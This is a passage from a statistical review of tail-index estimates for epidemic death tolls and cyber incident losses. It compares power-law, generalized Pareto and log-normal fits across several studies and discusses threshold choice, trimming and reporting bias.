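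Random deletion also seldom removes the epidemics that most affect the estimate. Refitting the same distribution without the Black Death lowers ξ to about 1.38, a tail index of 0.73. Keeping only the 18 large epidemics that began between 1485 and 2000 lowers ξ to about 1.18, a tail index of 0.85. Both values still imply an infinite mean, but 1.18 is only about a third of a standard error above the threshold of one. By comparison, Clauset's tail index for wars rose only from 0.53 to 0.57 without the Second World War.

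Updating the COVID-19 death toll barely changes the estimate of ξ. Cirillo and Taleb finished their paper in April 2020 and entered the pandemic at 133,500 deaths, below the threshold. The World Health Organization later estimated 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, a figure cited in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential* by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues. That toll would make COVID-19 the sixth-largest epidemic in the list, but it lowers ξ only from 1.62 to 1.61, because it is about what the fitted tail already implied.

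Cirillo and Taleb report the same conclusion for the lowest and highest estimates of each toll, and for tolls rescaled to today's population. Rescaling raises the toll of the plague of Justinian to 2.2 billion deaths and that of the Black Death to 2.7 billion. For unscaled tolls above the threshold, they calculate a shadow mean of 20.1 million deaths, compared with a sample average of 13.9 million. The shadow mean depends on how the analyst cuts off the tail near the size of the world population. Corral (2024), in *Moments of undersampled distributions*, varied only that choice and obtained means from 2.7 million to 29.9 million.

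### Deaths per head per year from 1600 to 1945

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) used a larger and more even record of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945. The record includes death tolls for 182 of these. Another 108 killed fewer than 10,000 people each, and for the remaining 105 the record includes only the date and duration.

They did not fit total deaths. They fitted what they call intensity,

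i = s / (d × S₀),

where s is the number of deaths, d the duration in years and S₀ the world population when the epidemic began. The 1918 influenza, with 32 million deaths over three years, had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year. The third plague pandemic killed 18.5 million people by Cirillo and Taleb's figures, more than half as many, but it lasted from 1855 to 1960. Its intensity was about forty times lower.

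Marani and colleagues chose this measure partly because deaths per year determine whether health services can cope. The measure is also not capped by the size of the world population, since the same number of deaths can always occur in a shorter time. They therefore did not need to assume how large an epidemic could be.

Their threshold is an intensity of 0.001 deaths per thousand people per year, which today would mean about 8,000 deaths a year. Of the 395 epidemics, 151 lie above it. The generalized Pareto fit gives a ξ of 1.40 and a tail index of 0.71. With 151 exceedances, the standard error of ξ should be about 0.20, so the estimate is two standard errors above one. This estimate is better supported than the other one, but it is for a different quantity.

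The index for intensity equals the index for total deaths only if intense epidemics last about as long as mild ones. If epidemics ten times as intense lasted half as long, total deaths would rise only fivefold for each tenfold rise in intensity. An index of 0.71 for intensity would then become an index of 1.02 for total deaths, and the mean would be finite. If intense epidemics lasted longer than mild ones, total deaths would have a heavier tail than intensity. Marani and colleagues note that connecting the two distributions would require the joint distribution of size and duration, which they did not estimate.

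They left out epidemics that were still active, such as HIV/AIDS, and those that ended because of vaccines or effective treatment, because they wanted to study how diseases spread and kill without medical intervention. They also dropped everything after 1945 because they could not establish what had ended many recent epidemics. This makes the sample more consistent, but the fitted tail reflects a world without antibiotics or modern vaccines, so it would overstate today's risk for any disease that medicine can stop.

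They also merged outbreaks of the same disease that overlapped in time, wherever they occurred, so several outbreaks of plague in seventeenth-century Europe can count as one event. As with wars, merging produces fewer and larger events.

### Letting the frequency vary

The number of new epidemics per year varied ninefold over the period. Marani and colleagues kept the distribution of intensity fixed and let the frequency change. If n epidemics begin in a year, and P(i) is the probability that a single epidemic stays below intensity i, the probability that all n stay below i is P(i)^n. They averaged this probability over the years in each 20-year window, using the actual number of epidemics in each year.

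Under their fit, a single epidemic has about a 0.35 percent chance of being at least as intense as the 1918 influenza. New epidemics were more frequent around 1918, and at that rate one this intense would be expected every 91 years. At the 2000–2019 rate, the interval is 400 years. It would fall to 127 years if diseases emerged three times as often as now, which the researchers consider plausible given the environmental changes that bring people into contact with animal viruses.

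The reported 95 percent interval for the present figure, 332 to 489 years, is much too narrow. It comes only from randomly changing the recorded intensities by up to 50 percent, so it ignores the uncertainty from having a limited number of epidemics. With the scale fixed, raising ξ by one standard error would reduce the 400-year estimate to about 240 years, and lowering it by one standard error would increase the estimate to about 770.

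### Corral's reanalysis

In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Álvaro Corral (2020) reanalyzed the 72 epidemics, fitting a pure power law above the lowest threshold at which it passed a goodness-of-fit test. That threshold was about 33,000 deaths, with 43 epidemics above it, and the tail index was 0.34. Above about 360,000 deaths, with 21 epidemics, the index was 0.45. It rose above one at the highest thresholds.

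These figures come from the same data as Cirillo and Taleb's 0.62, although they look incompatible with it. Corral's method is equivalent to Hill's formula, which gives 0.40 for Cirillo and Taleb's 25 largest tolls. Their generalized Pareto fit gives a higher index because it estimates the scale separately.

| Data | Quantity | Threshold | k | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb, 72 epidemics | deaths | 200,000 | 25 | 0.62 ± 0.20 |
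| Same, without the Black Death | deaths | 200,000 | 24 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Same, 1485–2000 only | deaths | 200,000 | 18 | 0.85 ± 0.37 |
| Corral, same 72 epidemics | deaths | 33,100 | 43 | 0.34 ± 0.05 |
| Corral, higher threshold | deaths | 364,000 | 21 | 0.45 ± 0.10 |
| Corral, 1485–2000 only | deaths | 13,800 | 38 | 0.33 ± 0.05 |
| Corral, rescaled | share of world population | 0.005% | 42 | 0.35 ± 0.05 |
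| Marani and colleagues, 1600–1945 | deaths per thousand people per year | 0.001 | 151 | 0.71 ± 0.10 |

Corral's main point is that the index keeps drifting as the threshold rises, whereas it would settle if the tail were a power law. He also takes the values above one as evidence against an extremely heavy tail, but this evidence is weak because Hill's formula gives an index above one only when five or fewer epidemics remain. The rise from 0.34 to 0.45 and then to about 0.6 above 10 million deaths is more interesting, because a log-normal distribution would produce such a rise.

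Corral therefore fitted a log-normal, cut off below 1,000 deaths, to all 72 epidemics. The fit gives the natural logarithm of the death toll a mean μ of 10.43 and a standard deviation σ of 3.60, and its goodness-of-fit test has a p-value of 0.94. The power law covers only the 43 largest epidemics. It passes its test with a p-value of about 0.2, partly because Corral chose the lowest threshold at which it would pass.

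He then drew samples of 72 events from the fitted log-normal, which has a finite mean, and made the same plots as Cirillo and Taleb. The simulated mean-excess plots rose like the real one. The simulated maximum-to-sum ratios did not approach zero within 72 events, and the Hill estimates drifted upward with the threshold as the real ones did. Cirillo and Taleb cite these plots as their reason for preferring an infinite mean despite the large standard error, so this result removes most of their case, though it does not show that the mean is finite.

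A more formal comparison gave the same result. For each threshold u, Corral divided the standard deviation of ln(x/u) by its average. The ratio is one for a power law and lower for a log-normal. For the 21 largest epidemics, the ratio was so close to one that the log-normal's extra parameter did not significantly improve the fit. With smaller epidemics included, the log-normal fitted significantly better. Log-normal data would be expected to give a similar pattern, because in the simulated log-normal samples the power law also remained acceptable for the largest events, 23 of them on average.

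One of Corral's criticisms of Cirillo and Taleb is too strong. He objects that Hill's formula always gives a positive ξ, so a positive value is no evidence of a power law, but their 1.62 comes from a generalized Pareto fit, in which ξ could have been negative. That fit still cannot show whether the deaths follow a power law or a log-normal. With a σ as large as 3.60, a log-normal's tail bends so slowly that a generalized Pareto fit to it would also tend to give a ξ above one at any threshold within the range of the data.

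### Gaps in the list

Most of the 72 epidemics come from a Wikipedia list, and Corral found large gaps in it. It has only one epidemic between 750 and 1450, the Black Death, but 11 since 2008. Of the 17 epidemics with fewer than 10,000 deaths, only two are in the first half of the list. Joaquín de Villalba's old history of Spanish epidemics includes ten that each killed more than 10,000 people and are missing from the list, and Corral sees no reason to think Spain is unusual.

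As with wars, a shortage of small events would make the tail look heavier than it was. Random deletion cannot correct for this, because it removes recorded epidemics and cannot restore unrecorded ones. The shortage could well be large enough to matter. For 1500 to 1900, the list has about three epidemics per century that killed at least 200,000 people. At that rate, the nineteen centuries before 1500 would have had almost 60, but the list has six. The world had fewer people then, so the true number was probably below 60, but surely more than six.

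Corral checked his fit using only the 50 epidemics that began between 1485 and 2000, when the rate of epidemics is fairly steady. His index barely changed, from 0.34 to 0.33. The index of the generalized Pareto fit changed more over the same period, rising from 0.62 to 0.85. With only 18 epidemics above 200,000 deaths, that difference could easily be due to chance.

Cirillo and Taleb do not seem to have replied to Corral in print. In late July, two weeks after Corral's first comment appeared, Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020) repeated in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* that the index is below one, and remarked that the log-normal has milder tails than the Pareto distribution "which has been shown to represent pandemics". But they were answering a different critic, the epidemiologist John Ioannidis, and the same remark was already in a June version of the paper (Taleb,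 2020). Taleb and colleagues also argue that a tail parameter, unlike an average, can be estimated fairly quickly as data accumulate. This is correct in principle, since the estimate's error shrinks with the square root of k, but almost 2,500 years of epidemics gave a k of only 25.

### How much the choice of model matters

The log-normal distribution fitted to epidemic deaths has a finite mean, but this offers little reassurance because the distribution behaves like an infinite-mean power law over nearly the whole range of death tolls that is physically possible.

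To see this, compare the slopes of the two survival functions on logarithmic axes. For a power law the slope is −α everywhere. For a log-normal it changes with size, and its steepness at x is

a(x) = φ(z) / {σ [1 − Φ(z)]}, with z = (ln x − μ)/σ,

where φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With Corral's values, a(x) is 0.41 at one million deaths, 0.56 at 10 million, 0.71 at 100 million and 0.88 at one billion. It reaches one at about 5.6 billion deaths. The slightly different parameters in Corral's first comment, *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), put that point at 5.1 billion.

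Under this log-normal, each tenfold band of death tolls contributes more to the mean than the band below it until the toll passes 14 billion, which is more than the number of people alive. The mean is therefore finite only because the contributions shrink at tolls that are impossible. About 56 percent of the mean comes from epidemics that would kill more than 8 billion people. Corral himself warns that log-normal risks can be enormous. Under his fit, an epidemic that has already passed one million deaths has an expected final toll of more than 100 million, while the 18 such epidemics in the list averaged about 20 million.

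The two models give only slightly different probabilities for large epidemics. The table shows the chance that an epidemic with more than 1,000 deaths exceeds a larger toll.

| Model | Over 10 million | Over 100 million | Over 1 billion | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cirillo and Taleb's generalized Pareto | 6.7% | 1.7% | 0.4% | infinite |
| Corral's power law above 33,100 | 8.4% | 3.8% | 1.7% | infinite |
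| Corral's log-normal | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.25% | finite |
| Recorded epidemics | 5 of 72 | 1 of 72 | none | |

The log-normal and the generalized Pareto distribution are nearly identical up to 100 million deaths and differ by less than a factor of two at one billion. The two power laws, which both have an infinite mean, differ by a factor of four. For pandemic planning, the analyst's choice of threshold and estimator matters more than whether the mean is finite.

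The figure of 5.6 billion depends on which epidemics go into the fit. For those between 1485 and 2000, Corral's log-normal has a σ of 3.13, and its steepness reaches one at about 430 million deaths. The mean then depends less on impossible events, and about a quarter of it comes from tolls above 8 billion. For tolls measured as a share of world population, σ is 4.04 and the steepness is only 0.70 at a toll equal to the whole population. In all three versions, the steepness is below one at every recorded toll, so averaging past epidemics would not have shown that the mean was finite.

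### Simulated pandemics

Madhav and colleagues estimated pandemic risk without fitting a curve to past death tolls. Their estimates first appeared in a 2023 working paper of the Center for Global Development and now appear in a chapter of the World Bank's *Disease Control Priorities* series. *Global health 2050*, the 2024 report of the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health, relies on them for its account of pandemic risk.

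They built a catalogue of 100,000 simulated versions of next year. In each one, new influenza viruses and coronaviruses may jump from animals to people somewhere in the world. The computer draws each virus's basic reproduction number (how many people one case infects when nobody is immune), fatality rate and other properties from probability distributions. It then simulates the virus's spread day by day through local populations connected by commuting and air travel, until transmission stops. How soon governments respond depends on how well prepared they are, and vaccines may become available.

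The average is 2.5 million deaths a year, nearly all of them from rare disasters. Only 1.4 percent of the simulated events kill more than 50 million people, but these events account for 68 percent of all deaths. The chance that deaths in a year exceed a given number falls as follows:

| Annual chance | Deaths exceeded | Tail index between this row and the one above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.6 million | |
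| 2.9% | 22 million | 0.4 |
| 1% | 68 million | 0.9 |
| 0.5% | 110 million | 1.4 |
| 0.1% | 220 million | 2.3 |

The curve is as flat as any of the historical fits up to a few tens of millions of deaths, then steepens quickly. Beyond 100 million deaths, it is much steeper than an infinite-mean tail. Among simulated events with more than 8 million deaths, about 3 percent exceed 200 million, compared with 14 percent under Cirillo and Taleb's fit and 12 percent under Corral's log-normal.

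Simulations and historical records give roughly similar estimates of how often pandemics like COVID-19 and the 1918 influenza occur. Madhav and colleagues expect a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 every 33 to 50 years, and Marani and colleagues expect one as intense every 59 years. The 1918 influenza, scaled to the present population, would kill about 130 million people. A year with that many deaths occurs roughly once in 200 to 330 years in Madhav and colleagues' simulations, while an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza occurs once in 400 years in Marani and colleagues' model. The two approaches disagree about larger events, for which neither has much evidence.

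The steep end of the simulated curve reflects the modellers' assumptions, which appear in the annexes to *Investing in Pandemic Prevention, Preparedness, and Response*, the volume that contains the chapter. The simulated influenza viruses have reproduction numbers no higher than 3, and their fatality rates come from a Pareto distribution with a tail index of 2.17 and a ceiling of 29 percent. Once a simulated pandemic has reached most of the world, deaths can grow further mainly through a higher fatality rate, so the index of 2.3 at the far end of the curve probably reflects little more than the assumed 2.17. These assumptions about the tail are reasonable for influenza, but the simulation cannot test them.

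The choice of diseases matters at least as much. Madhav and colleagues leave out bacterial diseases because treatments exist, and endemic diseases such as HIV/AIDS because their losses follow a regular pattern. Of the five largest epidemics in Cirillo and Taleb's list, three were plague, which is bacterial, one was HIV/AIDS, and only the 1918 influenza belongs to a category that the catalogue covers. Much of the gap between the simulated tail and the historical one therefore comes from a judgement that modern medicine has removed the diseases that made the historical tail so heavy. That is probably right for plague, but excluding HIV/AIDS is harder to justify because, as Madhav and colleagues point out, it would have counted as an unknown threat not long ago.

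The confidence intervals around the simulated curve, mostly 5 to 20 percent and wider in the far tail, measure only how much the results vary between subsets of the simulated years, so they do not cover any of this. Madhav and colleagues say so, and add that behaviour in a truly massive pandemic could differ from the model in either direction, with drastic controls stopping the disease or a collapse of society making it far worse.

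They use simulation because historical averages keep changing. They fitted distributions to the numbers of cases in outbreaks of dangerous animal viruses, first for 1970–1995, then for periods extended to 2010 and 2020, and each time the tail grew heavier and the mean rose. Such outbreaks may be getting worse, or the sample average may be drifting upward as it does in any heavy-tailed record. They suspect both. *An extended period of elevated influenza mortality risk follows the main waves* instead handles change by letting the tail vary. It models yearly influenza mortality after a pandemic with Pareto distributions that have a fixed maximum and a tail that becomes lighter over time.

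The catalogue also contains no pathogens unknown to science, no laboratory accidents and no deliberate releases. Madhav and colleagues call their figures a lower bound, partly for this reason.

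## Fits to cyber incident losses and breach sizes

Cyber incidents are far more numerous than wars or epidemics, so some fits use hundreds of large events, compared with Clauset's 51 wars or Cirillo and Taleb's 25 epidemics. But no complete list of incidents exists, and the partial lists measure different things. Some count the personal records exposed in each breach. Others give publicly reported company losses or losses that victims reported to the police. A tail index estimated for one measure may not hold for another.

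### Records exposed in data breaches

Maillart and Sornette estimated their index of 0.7 ± 0.1 from breaches that the Open Security Foundation listed from January 2000 to November 2008. Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette (2016) extended the work to 2015 in *The extreme risk of personal data breaches and the erosion of privacy*. They added breaches from the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse (PRC), a non-profit that collects reports of US breaches from government agencies and the press. For breaches of more than 50,000 records, they fitted a truncated Pareto distribution, which follows a power law up to a maximum size. The index fell from 0.57 in 2007 to 0.37 in 2015. The maximum was about 200 million records, and they expected it to grow by half within five years.

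In 2017 Yahoo said that hackers had reached all three billion of its accounts in 2013, which is 15 times the estimated maximum of 200 million. Raising the maximum to three billion while keeping the index at 0.37 increases the average breach size more than fivefold.

For the PRC breaches of January 2005 to September 2015, *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that a log-normal distribution described breach sizes well, and that neither the size nor the frequency of breaches had grown. The log-normal model covers breaches of every size, while the truncated Pareto covers only large ones, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. As with epidemics, a wide log-normal can look like a power law with an index below one over most of the observed range.

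The most thorough estimates come from Eling, Ibragimov and Ning's *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (2023). They used the PRC list up to 2019 and a much larger one from Advisen, a US company that compiles cyber incidents from news, court records and regulators' websites. They separated malicious incidents, such as hacking, from negligent ones, such as accidental disclosure, and estimated each tail with Hill's formula and with the corrected rank-size regression. They set the thresholds with two automatic rules, one by Hall and one their software calls dAMSE. Both search for the number of exceedances that minimises the estimator's expected error. In simulations, Hill's formula gave values that were too low under these rules, so Eling and colleagues preferred the regression.

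The regression gives indices between 0.43 and 0.50 for the PRC breaches. For malicious breaches in the Advisen data, it gives 0.82 with Hall's rule and 0.64 with dAMSE. Seven of the eight 95 percent intervals for records lie entirely below one, and the eighth comes from a fit to only 27 breaches.

These fits are weaker evidence for an infinite mean than they appear, because the narrowest intervals come from fits that mostly describe breaches outside the tail. Hall's rule kept 1,218 of the 1,553 negligent breaches in the PRC list, or 78 percent, so the resulting interval of 0.46 to 0.54 describes most negligent breaches rather than just the largest. Among malicious breaches, the index rises as the fitted share of the data shrinks. It is 0.43 for the top 28 percent of the PRC breaches and 0.48 for the top 8 percent, then 0.64 for the top 1.8 percent of the Advisen breaches and 0.82 for the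 top 0.9 percent. Another threshold rule gave 1.29 for the Advisen breaches, but Eling and colleagues set it aside because it disagreed with the others. Corral found the same kind of drift in epidemic deaths, and a log-normal distribution would produce it.

The maximum-to-sum ratio is more consistent with a very heavy tail. The 2,011 malicious breaches in the PRC data exposed about 7.3 billion records, and Yahoo's three billion accounts make up 41 percent of them. A tail index of about 0.6 would typically give such a share, though a single ratio is weak evidence here, as it was for wars.

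One index for all breaches may also hide differences between groups. Farkas, Lopez and Thomas (2021) fitted generalized Pareto regression trees to PRC data from January 2005 to January 2019. This method repeatedly splits the breaches by whichever characteristic most improves the fit, then fits a separate generalized Pareto distribution to each final group. According to Eling and colleagues' summary, health care, education and non-profit organisations had lighter tails than other sectors.

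### Money losses in public reports

Later papers often cite Eling and Wirfs (2019), *What are the actual costs of cyber risk events?*, as the source of a tail index of 0.6 to 0.7 for financial losses. Eling and Wirfs used text mining to find 1,579 cyber incidents in SAS OpRisk Global, a database of publicly reported operational losses above $100,000. Their data covers January 1995 to March 2014.

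Eling and colleagues applied the same text mining to the years since 2001 and found 2,123 incidents. The regression gives indices of 0.97 and 0.84 for malicious incidents, depending on the threshold rule, and 1.15 and 1.18 for negligent ones. All four intervals include one. This larger, newer sample therefore gives much less support for an infinite mean than the figure that later papers quote.

The Advisen data contain 5,789 incidents with a known financial loss. For malicious incidents, the estimated tail index is 0.90 or 0.85, depending on the fit, and both intervals extend slightly above one. For negligent incidents it is 0.64 or 0.54, with both intervals below one, but these fits use only 34 and 61 losses. Eling and colleagues' point estimates support their conclusion that cyber losses have an infinite mean in most cases, but six of the eight regression intervals for financial losses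 include an index of one.

A log-normal explains the malicious losses about as well. Their median is $150,000, and a quarter of them exceed $1.11 million. A log-normal with those two values has a σ of about 3.0 and a mean of about $12 million, compared with a recorded average of $17.8 million. For 2,476 losses drawn from it, Hill's formula should give tail indices of about 0.85 for the top 87 and 0.78 for the top 156. The real losses gave 0.84 and 0.76. A model with a finite mean, fitted only to the median and upper quartile, therefore closely reproduces both tail estimates.

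For negligent incidents, the same calculation predicts tail exponents of 0.88 and 0.78, well above the 0.55 and 0.45 that Hill's formula gave for the real losses. The real losses therefore have a heavier tail than a log-normal with the same median and upper quartile. However, there are only 357 of these incidents, and a few very large losses could explain the difference.

The heavy tail may not be specific to cyber losses. Eling and colleagues also fitted the non-cyber losses in the SAS database, such as ordinary fraud and processing mistakes. With Hall's rule, the index for non-cyber losses is 1.05 for malicious cases and 1.11 for negligent ones, close to the cyber values of 0.97 and 1.15. Either cyber losses resemble other operational losses, or the way SAS collects its cases shapes both tails. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022)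 reports that Cohen and colleagues (2019) found the two kinds of loss very similar, while Eling and Wirfs found them different.

### Leaving out the largest losses

The largest losses in these databases are the least reliable. Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues (2023) report in *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* that Advisen's totals combine fines, legal fees, lost income and court awards. Totals above a billion dollars tend to be round figures, and a defendant may never pay an award of that size in full.

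In some industries, a single such figure makes up about half or more of total losses. In Advisen's information sector, one loss of $5 billion accounts for 62 percent of the total across 668 incidents. It is almost certainly the penalty that the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on Facebook in 2019 for its privacy practices, rather than a loss from an attack. One loss of $4 billion accounts for 53 percent of the total in professional services, and one of $1 billion for 49 percent in public administration.

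Peters and colleagues therefore used a trimmed Hill estimator, which ignores the exact sizes of the k₀ largest losses. With the losses numbered from the largest down and u as the threshold, it is

ξ̂ = [(k₀ + 1) ln(x_(k₀+1)/u) + Σ ln(x_i/u)] / (k − k₀),

where the sum runs from i = k₀ + 2 to k. The largest remaining loss counts k₀ + 1 times, once for itself and once for each loss removed. This compensates for the missing ones, so if the tail is an exact power law, trimming leaves the estimate unchanged on average. In the made-up sample used earlier to explain Hill's formula, removing the 100-million-dollar loss changes the index only from 0.56 to 0.50.

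They removed between 1 and 20 losses in each of the five sectors with the most incidents, and fitted the tail to the 15 to 60 largest. In finance and insurance, and in administrative and support services, the estimate of ξ dropped well below one as soon as they removed any losses, which implies a finite mean. In the three sectors where a single loss makes up about half of the total or more (information, professional services and public administration), ξ was above one for some of these choices and below it for others.

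If trimming lowers ξ this much, the largest losses are bigger than the rest of the tail would suggest. Those loss figures may be wrong, as Peters and colleagues suspect, but if they are correct, the estimator has removed the events that decide whether the mean is finite. Trimming cannot distinguish these cases. The samples are also small. The standard error is 16 percent of the estimate with 40 losses left after trimming, and 32 percent with 10 left. Yet trimming cut the calculated insurance premiums by up to 86 percent in finance and up to 99.6 percent in public administration.

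The same paper lists much lower indices for every sector, from 0.09 to 0.38 by maximum likelihood. Each fit sets its threshold at the smallest loss on record, so it applies a single power law to the whole range of losses instead of estimating the tail. In the information sector, that range runs from $1 to $5 billion.

### Complaints to the French Gendarmerie

Dacorogna and colleagues found a finite mean in very different data, the cyber crime complaints registered by France's Gendarmerie Nationale between July 2015 and April 2019. The Gendarmerie polices the countryside and the outskirts of cities, where 55 percent of the French population lives. It registered 208,037 complaints, of which 60,985 included a positive loss. The median loss was €522 and the average was €3,477. The largest was about €8.1 million, only 3.8 percent of the total reported loss. Most victims were individuals, even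 among the very large losses, and 87.5 percent of the complaints about losses of €500 or more concerned fraud.

Local officers type in the loss amounts and make mistakes. Dacorogna and colleagues checked the 1,100 largest losses by reading each description. The usual error was a missing decimal point, which turned €500.00 into €50,000. No comparable check exists for the other databases, where an error of that size could easily make an ordinary loss look extreme.

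They joined a log-normal distribution for ordinary losses to a generalized Pareto tail, with an optional exponential piece between them, and used an algorithm to find where the tail begins. The exponential piece was unnecessary. The tail starts at €9,999 and has an index of 1.24, with a 95 percent interval of 1.21 to 1.26. They obtained the interval by refitting ten times, each time leaving out a different tenth of the data.

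That interval understates the uncertainty, because the model doesn't fit the large losses well. It puts 3.4 percent of losses above the threshold, but 4.9 percent (2,994 of 60,985) exceed it. It also underestimates the 99.5th percentile of losses by almost half. A maximum likelihood fit of the generalized Pareto distribution to the same 2,994 losses gives a ξ of 0.983, with an interval of 0.930 to 1.036. The index is then 1.02, with an interval of 0.97 to 1.08, so an infinite mean remains possible.

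A comparison in the paper's appendix gives better evidence for a finite mean. Dacorogna and colleagues ran 12 automatic threshold methods that all use Hill's formula. The methods chose very different thresholds, so together their results show how the index changes along the tail. The standard errors here are the index divided by √k.

| Threshold | Losses above it | α |
|---|---|---|
| €1,500 | about 15,200 | 0.88 ± 0.01 |
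| €7,478 | about 3,950 | 1.00 ± 0.02 |
| €28,100 | about 1,150 | 1.23 ± 0.04 |
| €100,000 | 263 | 1.47 ± 0.09 |
| €251,000 | about 67 | 1.75 ± 0.21 |
| €400,000 | 27 | 1.47 ± 0.28 |
| €982,101 | 7 | 1.22 ± 0.46 |

The index is below one only at low thresholds, where the fit includes many ordinary losses. Above €28,100 and above €100,000, it exceeds one by more than five standard errors. Doubt remains only when the fit is limited to the few dozen largest losses. A finite mean is therefore well supported for this population, but an index of 1.24 is not. A fit to losses above €1,500 would have implied an infinite mean, with a tiny standard error on the index, much like the fits to most of the PRC breaches.

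Insurance prices also point toward finite means, but they contain little information about the tail. Woods, Moore and Simpson (2021) inferred the loss distributions that would justify the prices US insurers filed between 2008 and 2018. Gamma and log-normal distributions, which both have finite means, fitted best. But most cyber policies pay less than $1 million, as Eling and colleagues note, so their prices hardly depend on whether a large loss would reach $10 million or $10 billion.

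### The estimates side by side

Where the table gives two values for a study, the first uses Hall's threshold rule and the second uses dAMSE. Ranges in brackets are 95 percent intervals.

| Study and data | Measure | Period | Threshold | k | Method | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and Sornette | records | 2000–2008 | not given | not given | power law | 0.7 ± 0.1 |
| Wheatley and colleagues | records | 2007–2015 | 50,000 | not given | truncated Pareto | 0.57, falling to 0.37 |
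| Eling and colleagues, PRC, malicious | records | 2005–2019 | automatic | 572; 166 | rank-size | 0.43 (0.38–0.48); 0.48 (0.38–0.59) |
| Same, negligent | records | 2005–2019 | automatic | 1,218; 172 | rank-size | 0.50 (0.46–0.54); 0.44 (0.35–0.53) |
| Eling and colleagues, Advisen, malicious | records | from 2001 | automatic | 332; 687 | rank-size | 0.82 (0.70–0.95); 0.64 (0.57–0.71) |
| Same, negligent | records | from 2001 | automatic | 2,055; 27 | rank-size | 0.38 (0.36–0.41); 0.74 (0.35–1.14) |
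| Eling and colleagues, Advisen, malicious | money | from 2001 | automatic | 87; 156 | rank-size | 0.90 (0.63–1.17); 0.85 (0.66–1.04) |
| Same, negligent | money | from 2001 | automatic | 34; 61 | rank-size | 0.64 (0.33–0.94); 0.54 (0.35–0.73) |
| Eling and colleagues, SAS, malicious | money | from 2001 | automatic | 67; 136 | rank-size | 0.97 (0.64–1.29); 0.84 (0.64–1.04) |
| Same, negligent | money | from 2001 | automatic | 43; 27 | rank-size | 1.15 (0.66–1.64); 1.18 (0.55–1.80) |
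| Peters and colleagues, Advisen, five sectors | money | 1990–2020 | varied | 15 to 60 | trimmed Hill | above 1 in two sectors, unstable in three |
| Dacorogna and colleagues | complaints | 2015–2019 | €9,999 | 2,994 | hybrid model | 1.24 (1.21–1.26) |
| Same | complaints | 2015–2019 | €9,999 | 2,994 | maximum likelihood | 1.02 (0.97–1.08) |
| Same | complaints | 2015–2019 | €100,000 | 263 | Hill | 1.47 (1.29–1.65) |

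### Which losses become public

Selective reporting is probably the most serious problem in the data on financial losses. If the chance that a loss of size x enters a database grows as x^c, the density of recorded losses is proportional to x^(−α−1) × x^c, so the recorded tail index is α − c instead of the true α. For example, if a loss ten times larger is twice as likely to become public, c is about 0.30, and a true index of 1.2 appears as 0.9, which makes a finite mean look infinite.

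The bias disappears at sizes where every loss becomes public, but that point may lie far out in the tail. Advisen has a known loss for only 4.6 percent of its malicious incidents. From there, the chance that a loss becomes public could double four times before nearing 100 percent. If it doubled with each tenfold increase in loss size, the bias could extend from losses of $100,000 to $1 billion.

Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) point out in *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* that companies are also reluctant to report incidents because they fear for their reputation. Of the 132,126 incidents they started with from the Advisen data, the researchers could use only 3,792, because the rest lacked a loss figure or basic facts about the company. The recorded tail is too heavy if companies hide small incidents and too light if they hide severe ones. Eling and colleagues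 cite research by Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) that suggests listed firms do both.

Eling and colleagues tested for this bias using US laws, introduced by states at different times, that require organisations to notify people whose data they have exposed. If the database had previously favoured large incidents, the incidents recorded after notification became compulsory should have involved smaller losses, smaller breaches and organisations with less revenue and fewer staff. They compared the six months before each law with the six months after in 17 states and found few significant differences and no clear pattern.

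This is a sensible idea, but the test is weak. A state needed only ten incidents in each period to qualify, and when losses vary by factors of thousands, such samples would be too small to detect any but very large changes. The laws also make breaches public without revealing their cost, so the test reveals little about which losses become known. Advisen began collecting data in 2007, four years after California's law took effect, so it had to use surviving evidence to reconstruct the incidents from before the law and from its first four years.

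The same bias in the French data would support the finite-mean result. If victims are more likely to report larger losses to the police, the true tail index is higher than the one estimated from police records.

### Records, money and the size of the victim

The cost of a breach is not proportional to the number of records exposed. Malavasi and colleagues mention a study by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, which found that the logarithm of the cost rises linearly with the logarithm of the number of records. If so, the cost grows as the number of records to some power b, and the index for money is the index for records divided by b. If b is 0.7, a breach with a hundred times as many records costs 25 times as much, and an index of 0.82 for records becomes 1.17 for money. The number of exposed records can therefore have an infinite mean while the cost has a finite one. This probably explains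 much of the gap between the two halves of the table.

The amount a victim can lose is also limited by what they have. Few French households could lose a million euros to fraud, which is a likely reason the French curve steepens above €100,000. A company can lose far more, but no more than roughly what it is worth, even if its customers and suppliers continue to suffer harm. These databases include that wider harm only where a court or regulator required payment for it.

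A tail index fitted to pooled data combines victims and causes that may have different tails. In an invented example, 90 percent of the losses above a threshold have an index of 1.5 and 10 percent have an index of 0.7. Among losses more than a hundred times the threshold, the smaller group accounts for about four fifths. A pooled fit gives an index between the two that depends on the threshold and describes neither group. Malavasi and colleagues address this by letting the tail index vary with time and with company characteristics such as revenue and staff.

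Advisen's data combine especially dissimilar kinds of loss. Privacy violations account for 2,738 of the 5,789 losses that Eling and colleagues counted, and most of these are lawsuits against firms that contacted consumers without permission. Eling and colleagues separated privacy violations from malicious and negligent incidents. Peters and colleagues divided the data by industry instead, so their tail estimates still include these lawsuits. Administrative and support services, one of the two sectors with a finite mean after trimming, includes call centres and debt collectors, so its tail index may reflect consumer lawsuits more than hacking.

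### Changes over time

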